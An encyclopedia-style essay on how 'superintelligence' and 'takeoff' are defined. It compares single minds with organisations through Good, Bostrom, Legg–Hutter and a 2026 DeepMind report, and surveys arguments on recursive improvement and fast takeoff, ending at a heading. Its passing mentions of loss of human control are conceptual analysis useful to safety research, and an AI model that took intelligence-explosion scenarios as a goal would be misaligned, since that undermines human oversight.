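# Superintelligence as a concept: single minds, organisations and the argument about takeoff

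## What "superintelligence" and "takeoff" mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability at which a system would do far better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) contrast it with human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be roughly as capable as a single person at most cognitive tasks. They call the transition from human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", and most of the argument about it is over how long it would take.

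Both terms depend on the standard of comparison. "Better than people" can mean better than any one person, or better than people working together. A company with tens of thousands of engineers can design an airliner, which no engineer alive could do alone. Organisations have therefore long been superhuman, in at least some respects, compared with one person. An AI could outthink every living scientist individually and still be less capable than an organisation. Writers on the subject have chosen different standards, and the best-known book on it uses both.

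### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with individuals, and requires it to be far better than the best of them in every intellectual field. A machine that revolutionised physics but wrote mediocre fiction would not qualify. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

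The question of whether a superintelligence would be one mind or many was there from the beginning. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good suggested that intelligent machines would do well to link up and act as a single machine, with an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by talking. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". The 1965 paper has a related idea about how the machine would work internally. Since the brain does an enormous number of things at once, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel" too.

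### Bostrom's three forms

The word "superintelligence" owes much of its popularity to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His general definition, as Wikipedia quotes it, covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in practically every field that matters. In a later chapter he makes the comparison with "the best current human minds" across many very general domains, and concedes that this wording is vague. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist who criticised the book in a lecture at Gresham College in London, explained that the definition has to include many domains because computers have long outperformed people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

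Bostrom then splits the idea into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the ways a thing can be better with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A *speed superintelligence* can do all that a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. The simplest example is a simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, uses a typical human mind as the baseline, so an average person sped up enough would qualify. This is slightly at odds with a general definition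 that requires more than the best human minds can do.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Firms, research communities and whole countries are collective intelligences in Bostrom's sense, since they solve problems that no member could solve alone. They improve with more members, better members, or better organisation. To illustrate collective superintelligence, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communications and a million times the present population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has about 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas arrive rapidly. The example assumes that output keeps rising as geniuses are added, which is an empirical matter. MegaEarth is loosely integrated,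 but Bostrom thinks such a system might eventually become a single mind if the links between its members tightened enough, which is close to what Good had said in 1962.

A collective superintelligence need not be wise. Bostrom imagines an organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, but collapses because it neglects a danger to its own existence. It would still have been a collective superintelligence before it collapsed.

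A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Nobody has experience of one, so Bostrom argues by analogy. Some large animals probably have more raw computing power than people do, yet they have no complex structured language and only a very limited ability to plan far ahead. Intensive training does not bring chimpanzees or dolphins up to the human level. A quality superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds a chimpanzee's. Bostrom also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. Particular talents seem to need particular mental machinery, and there may be valuable talents for which no human has the machinery.

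### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom argues that how much the form of a superintelligence matters depends on the time allowed. He separates a system's *direct reach*, which is what it can do as it stands, from its *indirect reach*, which is what it could do by first developing the technology to build something else.

All three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could in time create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if people can eventually build some form of superintelligence, but any of the three forms could create the others much faster than humans could.

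The three forms of superintelligence differ in their direct reach. A speed superintelligence suits tasks made of a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. A collective suits tasks that need many perspectives and skills, or that split into parts its members can work on and check separately. A quality superintelligence would be the most capable, in a sense Bostrom admits is vague, because it might solve problems that no number of ordinary minds could solve at any speed. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hacks could write *In Search of Lost Time*, as one gifted novelist did. A loose collective is most likely to fail at problems that have many interdependent parts and whose solutions can't be verified one step at a time. He suggests that these include some scientific breakthroughs and some strategic thinking.

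The reading guide goes further than Bostrom on speed, suggesting that a speed intelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner than one. A collective also needs a divisible task, loses time to communication between its parts, and has no single member as fast as the speed intelligence. Diversity is the obvious exception, since groups bring together people who know different things. The guide's reply is that one fast system could take up different approaches in turn. That works if the system can really think in different ways, which would be hard for a single sped-up person.

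The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but those differences matter less if indirect reach lets one form soon build another. If a large population of human-level AIs could build a quality superintelligence within months, the difference between the two would be short-lived. If it took them half a century, people would live with the collective's blind spots for most of a lifetime.

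### Two yardsticks in one book

Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence compares a system with humans, or in one wording with the best human minds. His definition of collective superintelligence sets a much higher standard, because it compares the system with "any current cognitive system", which includes every existing company, government and scientific field.

Suppose an AI system does research exactly as well as the world's best laboratory, which has five thousand staff, and does everything else to a similar standard. If the system is a single mind, it is a superintelligence, because it greatly exceeds the best human minds. Five thousand human-level programs passing messages to one another would not be a superintelligence, because together they would only match an existing organisation. The output is the same in both cases, and the effect on everyone else presumably is too.

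This matters for anyone who uses the word to mark a point at which something important happens, such as a sudden speeding-up of research or a loss of human control. Whatever happens at that point ought to depend on what the system can do, and a threshold that moves with the number of parts inside is poorly suited to marking it. It also decides the standing of human organisations in advance. Under the general definition there is at least a case that a large company is already superintelligent. Under the collective definition there cannot be, because present-day companies are among the things that a candidate has to beat. (Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had already excluded companies and the scientific community.)

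There is some case for the higher bar, because Bostrom wanted a word for a drastic change, and he says a 50 per cent rise in world population would fall well short of one. He also sets the bar relative to the early twenty-first century, because collective intelligence has grown by very large factors before. World population alone has risen at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and by the standards of that age present humanity might come close to counting as a superintelligence. The choice between the two yardsticks may matter less for a quality superintelligence, since a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees would very likely surpass a good laboratory too. The choice causes the most trouble for systems that are somewhat better than the best people and about as good as the best institutions, and the first systems to be called superintelligent could well be of that sort.

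### A measure without a threshold

One way to avoid the quarrel over yardsticks is to measure intelligence without reference to humans at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a measure in 2007. In words, the intelligence of an agent is its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. As a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

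Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action given everything it has observed so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much. An agent scores high if it does well in whatever environment it meets, but scores almost nothing if it does well only in one complicated game.

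Nobody can calculate this number, since there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so its use is conceptual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, takes from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the score by definition but that no computer can run. Everything that can be built lies below it. The report acknowledges that "all computable tasks" may strike some readers as too broad, and notes that the set could be restricted to tasks of present or future human interest. It also warns that real systems will be uneven, far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others, even if the underlying scale is smooth.

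Two features of the formula bear on the dispute about single minds and groups. First, the score does not depend on how many minds produce the actions, so a firm that takes in information and acts on it has a policy and, in principle, a score. Second, the score does not depend on speed. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent that spends a year on each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second, and a speed superintelligence would not score higher for being fast.

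### Definitions in current use

The word entered public policy debate in October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It has drawn more than 70,000 signatures, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the backers. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" may mean each human taken separately, as in Good's definition, or all of them together, which would be much harder to meet. This ambiguity is acceptable in a petition,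 but a law prohibiting superintelligence would need to specify which meaning applies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to avoid the word "superintelligence" and writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the version in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields runs as millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. (A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model; many can run at once on enough hardware.) The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do. This description includes all three of Bostrom's ingredients, though the quality is only that of an outstanding human, or somewhat better. The phrase describes a population of copies but doesn't specify how well they work together.

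Genewein and colleagues set the most explicit thresholds. They define AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They chose groups because a single AI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, as today's language models do, and with a high enough threshold they don't have to say where an individual ends and a collective begins.

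The authors then specify that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should take a tenth of the time or less. They include a date because human ability grows with human tools. Without a cut-off, people could match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it. Experts with the technology of 2010 have the internet and good computers, but the authors think these are not enough to build an ASI.

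Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a different bar, under which a system is an ASI when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. That bar could be much higher, because people may continue to improve AI's performance for a long time. It could also lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would no longer be needed, when people would still have to decide which outputs are worth having. Genewein and colleagues also accept that a system that only matches experts in every area would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. Their own bar remains a thought experiment, since nobody will isolate ten thousand specialists for a decade with old laptops, but it specifies the comparison group, its size, and how long it has to work.

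The US government recently adopted a different meaning of the term. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order gives the phrase the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, according to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. That meaning currently sets no threshold of ability and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, including spam filters. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to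 call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four imaginary or real systems. "Human-level" here means the level of a typical person, and the copies in the second column run at human speed. The Legg–Hutter measure is left out because it scores systems without classifying them as superintelligent or not.

| Definition | A large research company | Ten million copies of a human-level AI | One human-level mind run 1,000 times faster | One mind far beyond the best humans |
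|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Superintelligence, general (2014) | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, if speed counts as performance | Yes |
| Speed form (2014) | No | No | Yes | Only if it is also much faster |
| Collective form (2014) | No | Only if it vastly outperforms every existing institution | No | No |
| Quality form (2014) | No | No | No | Yes, if at least as fast as a person |
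| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | No | Depends on the meaning of "all humans" | Depends on whether faster means better | Yes against each human; open against all together |
| Country of geniuses (2026) | No | No: enough copies, but no geniuses | No | No: a genius, but only one |
| ASI, measured against groups of experts (2026) | No | Open | Unlikely | Open |

No system passes every test. The single brilliant mind does best, mainly because Good and Bostrom were thinking of something like it when they wrote. Even so, it might not pass the test set by Genewein and colleagues, because a mind can be far better than any physicist and still do worse than ten thousand physicists working for ten years.

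The ten million copies are the hardest case because they put in far more hours than the experts but have only median ability. Ten thousand experts, a low reading of "tens of thousands", put in 100,000 person-years of work over ten years. An ASI would have about one year to do better. In that year the ten million copies put in ten million person-years, a hundred times as much as the experts, while the mind running at a thousand times human speed puts in a thousand, a hundredth as much. These totals are a poor guide to whether either qualifies as an ASI. A hundred median people do not add up to one expert on a problem that none of them understands. The fast mind never has to explain its work to a colleague, so its thousand years may be worth more than the total suggests on a problem that can't be divided.

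Ten million copies would not meet Bostrom's standard for collective superintelligence through numbers alone. They would equal a little over a tenth of one per cent of the world's population, and he thought that adding 50 per cent would not be enough. To qualify, the copies would have to be organised far better than people are. Bostrom gives some reasons to think they might be. Identical programs can share a goal, which spares them much of the friction of human organisations, and they may be able to exchange memories directly. Most of the entries in that column depend on how much such advantages help in practice.

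### Takeoff, recursive improvement and intelligence explosion

Bostrom starts the clock on a takeoff when a machine matches a representative adult who has the usual sources of information and technical aids of a developed country. The machine later draws level with the combined intellect of humanity, and the takeoff ends when it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, vastly above that combined level. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading guide to his next chapter, gives his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He expresses the pace at any moment as a ratio:

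$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how difficult the system is to improve. Neither quantity has units, so the equation cannot be used by itself to make predictions, but it does separate effort from difficulty, which people confuse.

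*Recursive improvement* is the loop in which AI does some of the research that produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. In Bostrom's terms, the system itself begins to supply the optimisation power. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff driven by that loop, with each gain speeding up the next. The loop can run without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues count AI that curates or creates training data for its successors as a form of recursive improvement, and think it is plausibly happening already. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, AI can take over more and more of the research while progress stays steady or slows.

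The length of a takeoff also depends on which definition of superintelligence marks its end. Suppose AI took one year to go from human level to far beyond the best individuals, and another thirty to far exceed humanity's combined intellect. Two people who agreed on these events could still classify the takeoff differently, as moderate if it ended with Good's ultraintelligent machine or slow if it ended with Bostrom's strong superintelligence.

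## Whether an organisation can count as superintelligent

People sometimes suggest that companies, governments and the scientific community are already superintelligent. Most writers on AI disagree, for several reasons, some of which would not apply to an organisation of AI systems.

### Organisations as agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are already intelligent agents. Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, uses a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation does both, and it also has goals, makes plans and commits resources to them. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. It draws conclusions through set business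 processes, or by having one person propose a decision and others check it against the company's priorities. Kuipers extends the argument to a "genus" of corporate entities that includes unions, churches and governments.

Kuipers argues that a large firm can be an agent distinct from the people in it, though one could object that those people do all the thinking. He concedes the objection for a tiny firm, whose agency is indistinguishable from its founder's. But Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which Kuipers argues it could not have done if Jobs and the company had been the same agent. He accepts that the firing could be described as office politics among senior managers, but thinks such politics is also how a corporation makes a decision, much as competition between excited and inhibited neurons settles which of them fires.

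There is some evidence that working in groups makes people more capable. AI Impacts' preliminary study *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) found that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence in direct competition. AI Impacts suggests this is because members can specialise, catch each other's mistakes and teach each other things that would take far longer to work out alone, and because the average of many people's estimates is usually more reliable than a single estimate.

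Organisations can also outlive their members. Kuipers calls them potentially immortal, and notes that compound interest becomes very powerful after several decades. Many companies don't last long enough to benefit much. A 2010 *New York Times Magazine* article put the average life of a modern corporation at 40 to 50 years, which is shorter than most human lives, though some churches and states have lasted for many centuries. The commenter gwern quoted the article in the discussion of *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an essay that counts organisations as intelligent because they have preferences and a great deal of power to act on them.

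Kuipers does not claim that corporations are superintelligent. He thinks they are probably not conscious, and says they have no conscience and no imagination, meaning the ability to picture something that does not exist yet. He says individual people are far better than any corporate entity at innovative design.

### How a group can disagree with all its members

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the standard account of group agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises the account as holding that a group is an agent in its own right if it represents how things are, has motivations, and can process the two. The members don't need to share beliefs or desires.

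A group that votes on linked questions can come to hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that the company should build if demand will last, the site is safe and the loan is affordable, and otherwise should not. Each director doubts a different one of these conditions.

| | Will demand last? | Is the site safe? | Is the loan affordable? | Build? |
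|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes the factory, but each of the three conditions has a two-to-one majority, and the company should build if all three hold. If the board decides by its votes on the conditions, it will build a factory that all three directors consider a mistake. If it votes directly on the factory, it will reject the plan while officially accepting every reason for it. This contradiction will cause trouble when a later decision depends on the same conditions, for instance if the board has already told its bank that it can afford the loan.

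List and Pettit conclude from cases like this that a group cannot always stay consistent by adopting its members' majority opinion on each question. To reason coherently over time, it must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. This is a good argument for treating the group's judgements as separate from its members', but it doesn't show that they are better. The board that builds the factory has overruled three people who each saw a possible problem, and at least one of them may have been right.

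### Where organisations fall short

Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, he wrote, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In a related objection to the essay gwern was discussing, Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher, argued that organisations are less versatile than people.

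An organisation can partly get around this by delegating. A company can send a spokesman to hold a conversation or hire a violinist to play the violin. It will then do as well as the person it picks, but no better, so it still falls short of Bostrom's definition. When the organisation has to respond as a whole, it tends to be slow. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies, governments and academic fields all seem to move more slowly than the people in them. A shop assistant can react to a thief within seconds, while head office may take months to change its security policy.

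Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the two one ability at a time. (Arbital was a reference website, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI safety.) Companies, like the people in them, can reason across different fields, understand the wider strategic situation, and model other people well enough to deceive them. They are strongly superhuman at work that divides well among many people, such as designing an airliner, but at work that doesn't, they range from worse than a typical person to about as good as a very able one.

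Go is Arbital's example of such work. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its strongest Go player, but it would probably not have played far above that player's level. The world champion would have beaten it. Something similar happened in chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team that voted on its moves over the internet. Companies also have no basic advantage in speed, because adding people does not make any of them think faster.

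Two of Arbital's tests are more demanding, since they compare a company with any outsider who might do better. An agent is *epistemically efficient* if nobody can predictably improve on its estimates, and *instrumentally efficient* if nobody can see a better strategy for reaching its goals. Companies generally fail both tests. Their share prices often drop after they do something stupid, which suggests that traders recognised a mistake the managers had missed.

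Share prices are efficient, according to Arbital, and a large group of people produces them. So one kind of human group passes a test that companies fail, but only for forecasts that events will soon confirm or refute. Nobody knows a comparable way to pool people's strategic judgement. In Arbital's view, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

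AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives two more examples. No number of people could program an operating system in one minute. And Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists in his place would probably have failed.

### Ideas that no member could have

The ten thousand physicists are the hardest case for anyone who thinks a group can be superintelligent. Perhaps a group can't produce or recognise an idea that is beyond all its members. If so, the ability of its best members limits what it can think of, however many people it adds.

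Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose each member of a team proposes one strategy, and the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the team always picks the best proposal, its average result is about 115 with ten members, 125 with a hundred, 132 with a thousand and 149 with a million. Growing from a hundred members to a million raises the average slightly less than growing from one to a hundred. Even these figures are generous, because they depend on people's ideas being independent and on the team being able to tell which idea is best.

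Recognising the best idea can be as hard as coming up with it. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that expert commentators at first thought was a mistake, but that turned out to be central to its victory. If a junior employee of a company that played Go had suggested that move, the company's experts would very likely have rejected it.

But people can often test an idea they don't understand. Engineers can put two wings in a wind tunnel and keep the better one without knowing why it is better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. The ceiling on recognition therefore applies mainly where tests are expensive or impossible, as in strategy. A company can carry out a particular merger only once and never finds out what would have happened without it.

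Groups can also produce results too large for any one member, provided each piece is small enough for an individual to handle. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of modern algebra, in several hundred papers totalling tens of thousands of pages. Few people, if any, have read the whole proof, although individual mathematicians could follow each part. Even general relativity was less of a solo achievement than the example suggests. Einstein built it on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed about sixty years earlier, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him learn the mathematics. But somebody still had to see that the pieces belonged together, and ten thousand average physicists might never have done so.

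A reader commenting on AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* raised a deeper problem for the objection, suggesting that many human-level minds could interact in a way that emulates a greater mind. In principle this must be possible if a computer could run such a mind, because people can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. Nobody taking part would need to understand the resulting thoughts, just as no neuron understands what a brain is thinking.

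People simulating a brain by carrying out its operations themselves would be very slow. Bostrom's 1998 paper gives estimates of the human brain's computing power ranging from 10<sup>14</sup> to about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. If all eight billion people alive did one operation per second, they would need about 145 days to reproduce one second of one person's thought at the highest estimate, and about three and a half hours at the lowest. They would also need the right program, which nobody has written.

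A group can, in principle, have ideas that none of its members could have alone. Human groups probably can't do this for ideas that are hard both to split into parts and to test, because people exchange information far too slowly.

### Limits of groups and limits of people

It therefore helps to separate the limits that come from being a group from those that come from being a group of humans. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Their list is about biological intelligence in general, and the right-hand column of the table applies it to organisations.

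| Digital advantage | Limit of human organisations that it would ease |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed: current language models can take in several books in seconds | People speak and read slowly, so most of them never learn what their colleagues know |
| Internal processing speed: extra computing power can speed up a chain of steps or run more of them side by side | Work that must happen in sequence can go no faster than a person thinks |
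| Working memory and memorisation, potentially far larger than a human's | No member can hold a large problem in mind, so the organisation has to cut it up |
| Substrate independence: a system can move to another computer, or spread over several | Skills disappear when people fall ill, retire or die |
| Lossless replication: a copy includes the original's memories as well as its code | Each new specialist takes years to train, and exceptional people are scarce |
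| High-bandwidth sharing of experience: AI systems can store and replay each other's inputs and outputs, and identical copies can pool what they learn directly | People pass on experience through words and demonstration, and much of it gets lost |

Faster communication could also change how organisations are structured. Human organisations need layers of management partly because nobody can listen to ten thousand people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee, which would allow more central planning with fewer layers. Bostrom's point about conversation would also be much weaker, because a fast enough collective could consult thousands of its members in the pause between a question and its answer.

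None of the six advantages directly removes divergent interests. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a gain for the company because she fears personal legal liability. Copies of one AI system have no separate careers or families to protect, but some conflict in human companies comes from the division of labour rather than from private life. A sales department and a safety department have different targets, and two identical copies given those two jobs might also end up at odds.

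Any group would be limited by factors such as the effort of coordination and the difficulty of dividing certain tasks. A group can also perform worse if its members are too similar. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Today's AI collectives are often specialised only superficially, with the same general model receiving different instructions for different roles. The researchers say it is an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can be more than the sum of its parts.

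If a company makes a thousand copies of its best analyst, it doesn't have to train each one separately, but the copies will tend to overlook the same things, and the company would learn little more from a vote among them than from the original analyst's opinion. Sharing every experience would make the copies even more alike. An AI organisation might deliberately train its members differently, giving up some of the benefit of copying to regain diversity.

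None of the six advantages directly gives a group a member with Einstein's ability. Running a copy of an average physicist faster gives it more time but doesn't make it a better physicist. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence. Anyone who accepts the example of the ten thousand physicists has reason to doubt that such a group would be superintelligent, unless extra time and better communication can make up for a lack of insight.

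### A test for when a group is one agent

How capable a group is and whether it acts as a single agent are separate questions. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test for the second, prompted by the worry that several simple AI systems might accidentally combine into an agent with goals that none of them has individually. They count a group as one agent when a model that treats it as a single rational decision-maker correctly predicts its behaviour. The model also has to predict what happens after an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the members' preferences or behaviour. In simplified notation, the requirement is:

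$$P_{y}\big(\tau(V)\big)=P^{*}_{\omega(y)}\big(V^{*}\big)$$

$V$ are the variables of a detailed model in which each member appears separately, and $V^{*}$ are those of a simpler model in which the group is one decision-maker. $P$ and $P^{*}$ are the two models' probabilities. $y$ is the intervention on the members, and $\omega(y)$ is the matching intervention on the simpler model. The function $\tau$ translates outcomes in the detailed model into the simpler model's terms. The two sides are equal when both models give the same probabilities for what happens after the intervention.

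The decision-maker in the simple model must also be rational in some specified sense, such as always choosing what best serves its goal given what everyone else is doing. This requirement alone is too weak, because even a stone counts as perfectly rational if it is treated as indifferent to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore use the term "non-trivial agent" only for a decision-maker whose behaviour changes when its circumstances do. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if all its members follow fixed policies whatever happens around them.

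The researchers illustrate the test with a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated the level of pollution each country would settle on if every citizen were a separate player. They checked how well a model with only five players, one per country, could predict the result, and compared it with a baseline that assumed the changes had no effect.

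How well the five-player model did against the baseline depended on the voting rule. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, which charges people for the effect of their votes on others, its error was 95 per cent smaller than the baseline's. Under median voting, where the middle vote wins, its error was 89 per cent smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the country, the model did 9 per cent worse than the baseline. Such a country has no stable goal to model, because its policy depends on who is chosen.

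This is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. But it treats group agency as a measurable matter of degree, and the result depends on the group's decision rules as well as its members. As with the board and its factory, passing the test does not show that a group is intelligent. A country whose citizens wanted the wrong things could behave exactly like a single rational agent and still choose a level of pollution that ruins it.

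### Mind, agency and performance

Whether an organisation is a mind matters most for questions of responsibility and moral status, whose answers do not depend on how good the organisation is at research. Kuipers argues that a corporation is not a person, because it cannot feel pain, fear, shame or guilt, and so cannot take responsibility the way a human adult can. He prefers the term "legal agent" to "legal person". If companies were conscious, people might also have to ask whether dissolving one harmed it.

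Bostrom's 1998 claim that companies are not intellects is less clear. He may have meant that a company's parts are too loosely connected to respond as one, which would fit his example of the conversation. In that case, an organisation of AI systems with much faster links might qualify as an intellect. He can't have meant that companies lack consciousness, since he left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, or that they have many parts, since he allowed a superintelligence to be a network of computers.

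Agency matters for predicting what an organisation will try to do, but a system can perform well without it. A stock market produces estimates that hardly anyone can beat, yet has no goal of its own. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that the superintelligent AI people fear sounds a lot like modern capitalism, since both pursue one aim relentlessly and ignore everything else that people value. Alexander agrees that they are similar, and attributes this to corporations and future superintelligences both being non-human optimisers, a category in which he also puts evolution. Evolution has produced eyes and brains without any ability to plan, but has taken hundreds of millions of years to do so, so very little can be inferred about something's capability from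 its being a non-human optimiser.

Predictions about the pace of research depend only on performance. A company of AI copies might make discoveries faster than any human institution even if it had no consciousness and failed the causal test because its departments worked against each other.

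## The arguments for and against a fast takeoff

Writers on AI developed most of the arguments about takeoff before anyone could test them. The arguments address two questions that people often treat as one: how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, and whether a single system or project would get far ahead of everyone else. Very fast progress would not necessarily produce a single leader, because many competing firms could advance together, and one firm could still become dominant if progress were fairly slow.

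### Good's argument, step by step

Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines leads to a fast intelligence explosion only if four things are true:

1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. That machine can design a machine better than itself, and so can its successors.
3. The improvements do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.
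4. Each generation does not take much longer to build than the one before.

Good's definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than any person, but not that it could improve on itself. It might find a slightly better design than its makers did and then get stuck. Even an endless series of improvements can add up to little. If the first redesign adds ten points to some score and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total gain never reaches twenty points. There are also practical delays. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips indefinitely.

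Good compared his machine with individuals, but large teams design today's leading AI systems, using the published work of thousands of other people. A machine that was better than any single engineer at an AI company might add only as much as one outstanding new employee. A thousand copies of it could add far more, but then the group, rather than any one machine, would be outperforming the company's staff.

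*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" in different senses. When he infers that a superintelligence would be better than people at building AI, he means the whole range of human mental skills, including building AI. When he infers that its intelligence would grow exponentially, he means a single quantity, something like IQ. A range of separate skills has no single number that can grow, and a machine with a very high score on an IQ-like scale might be useless at building AI. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning. An explosion doesn't strictly require a single quantity, but all the skills that matter for AI research would have to improve together, because otherwise the weakest could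 hold back the rest.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

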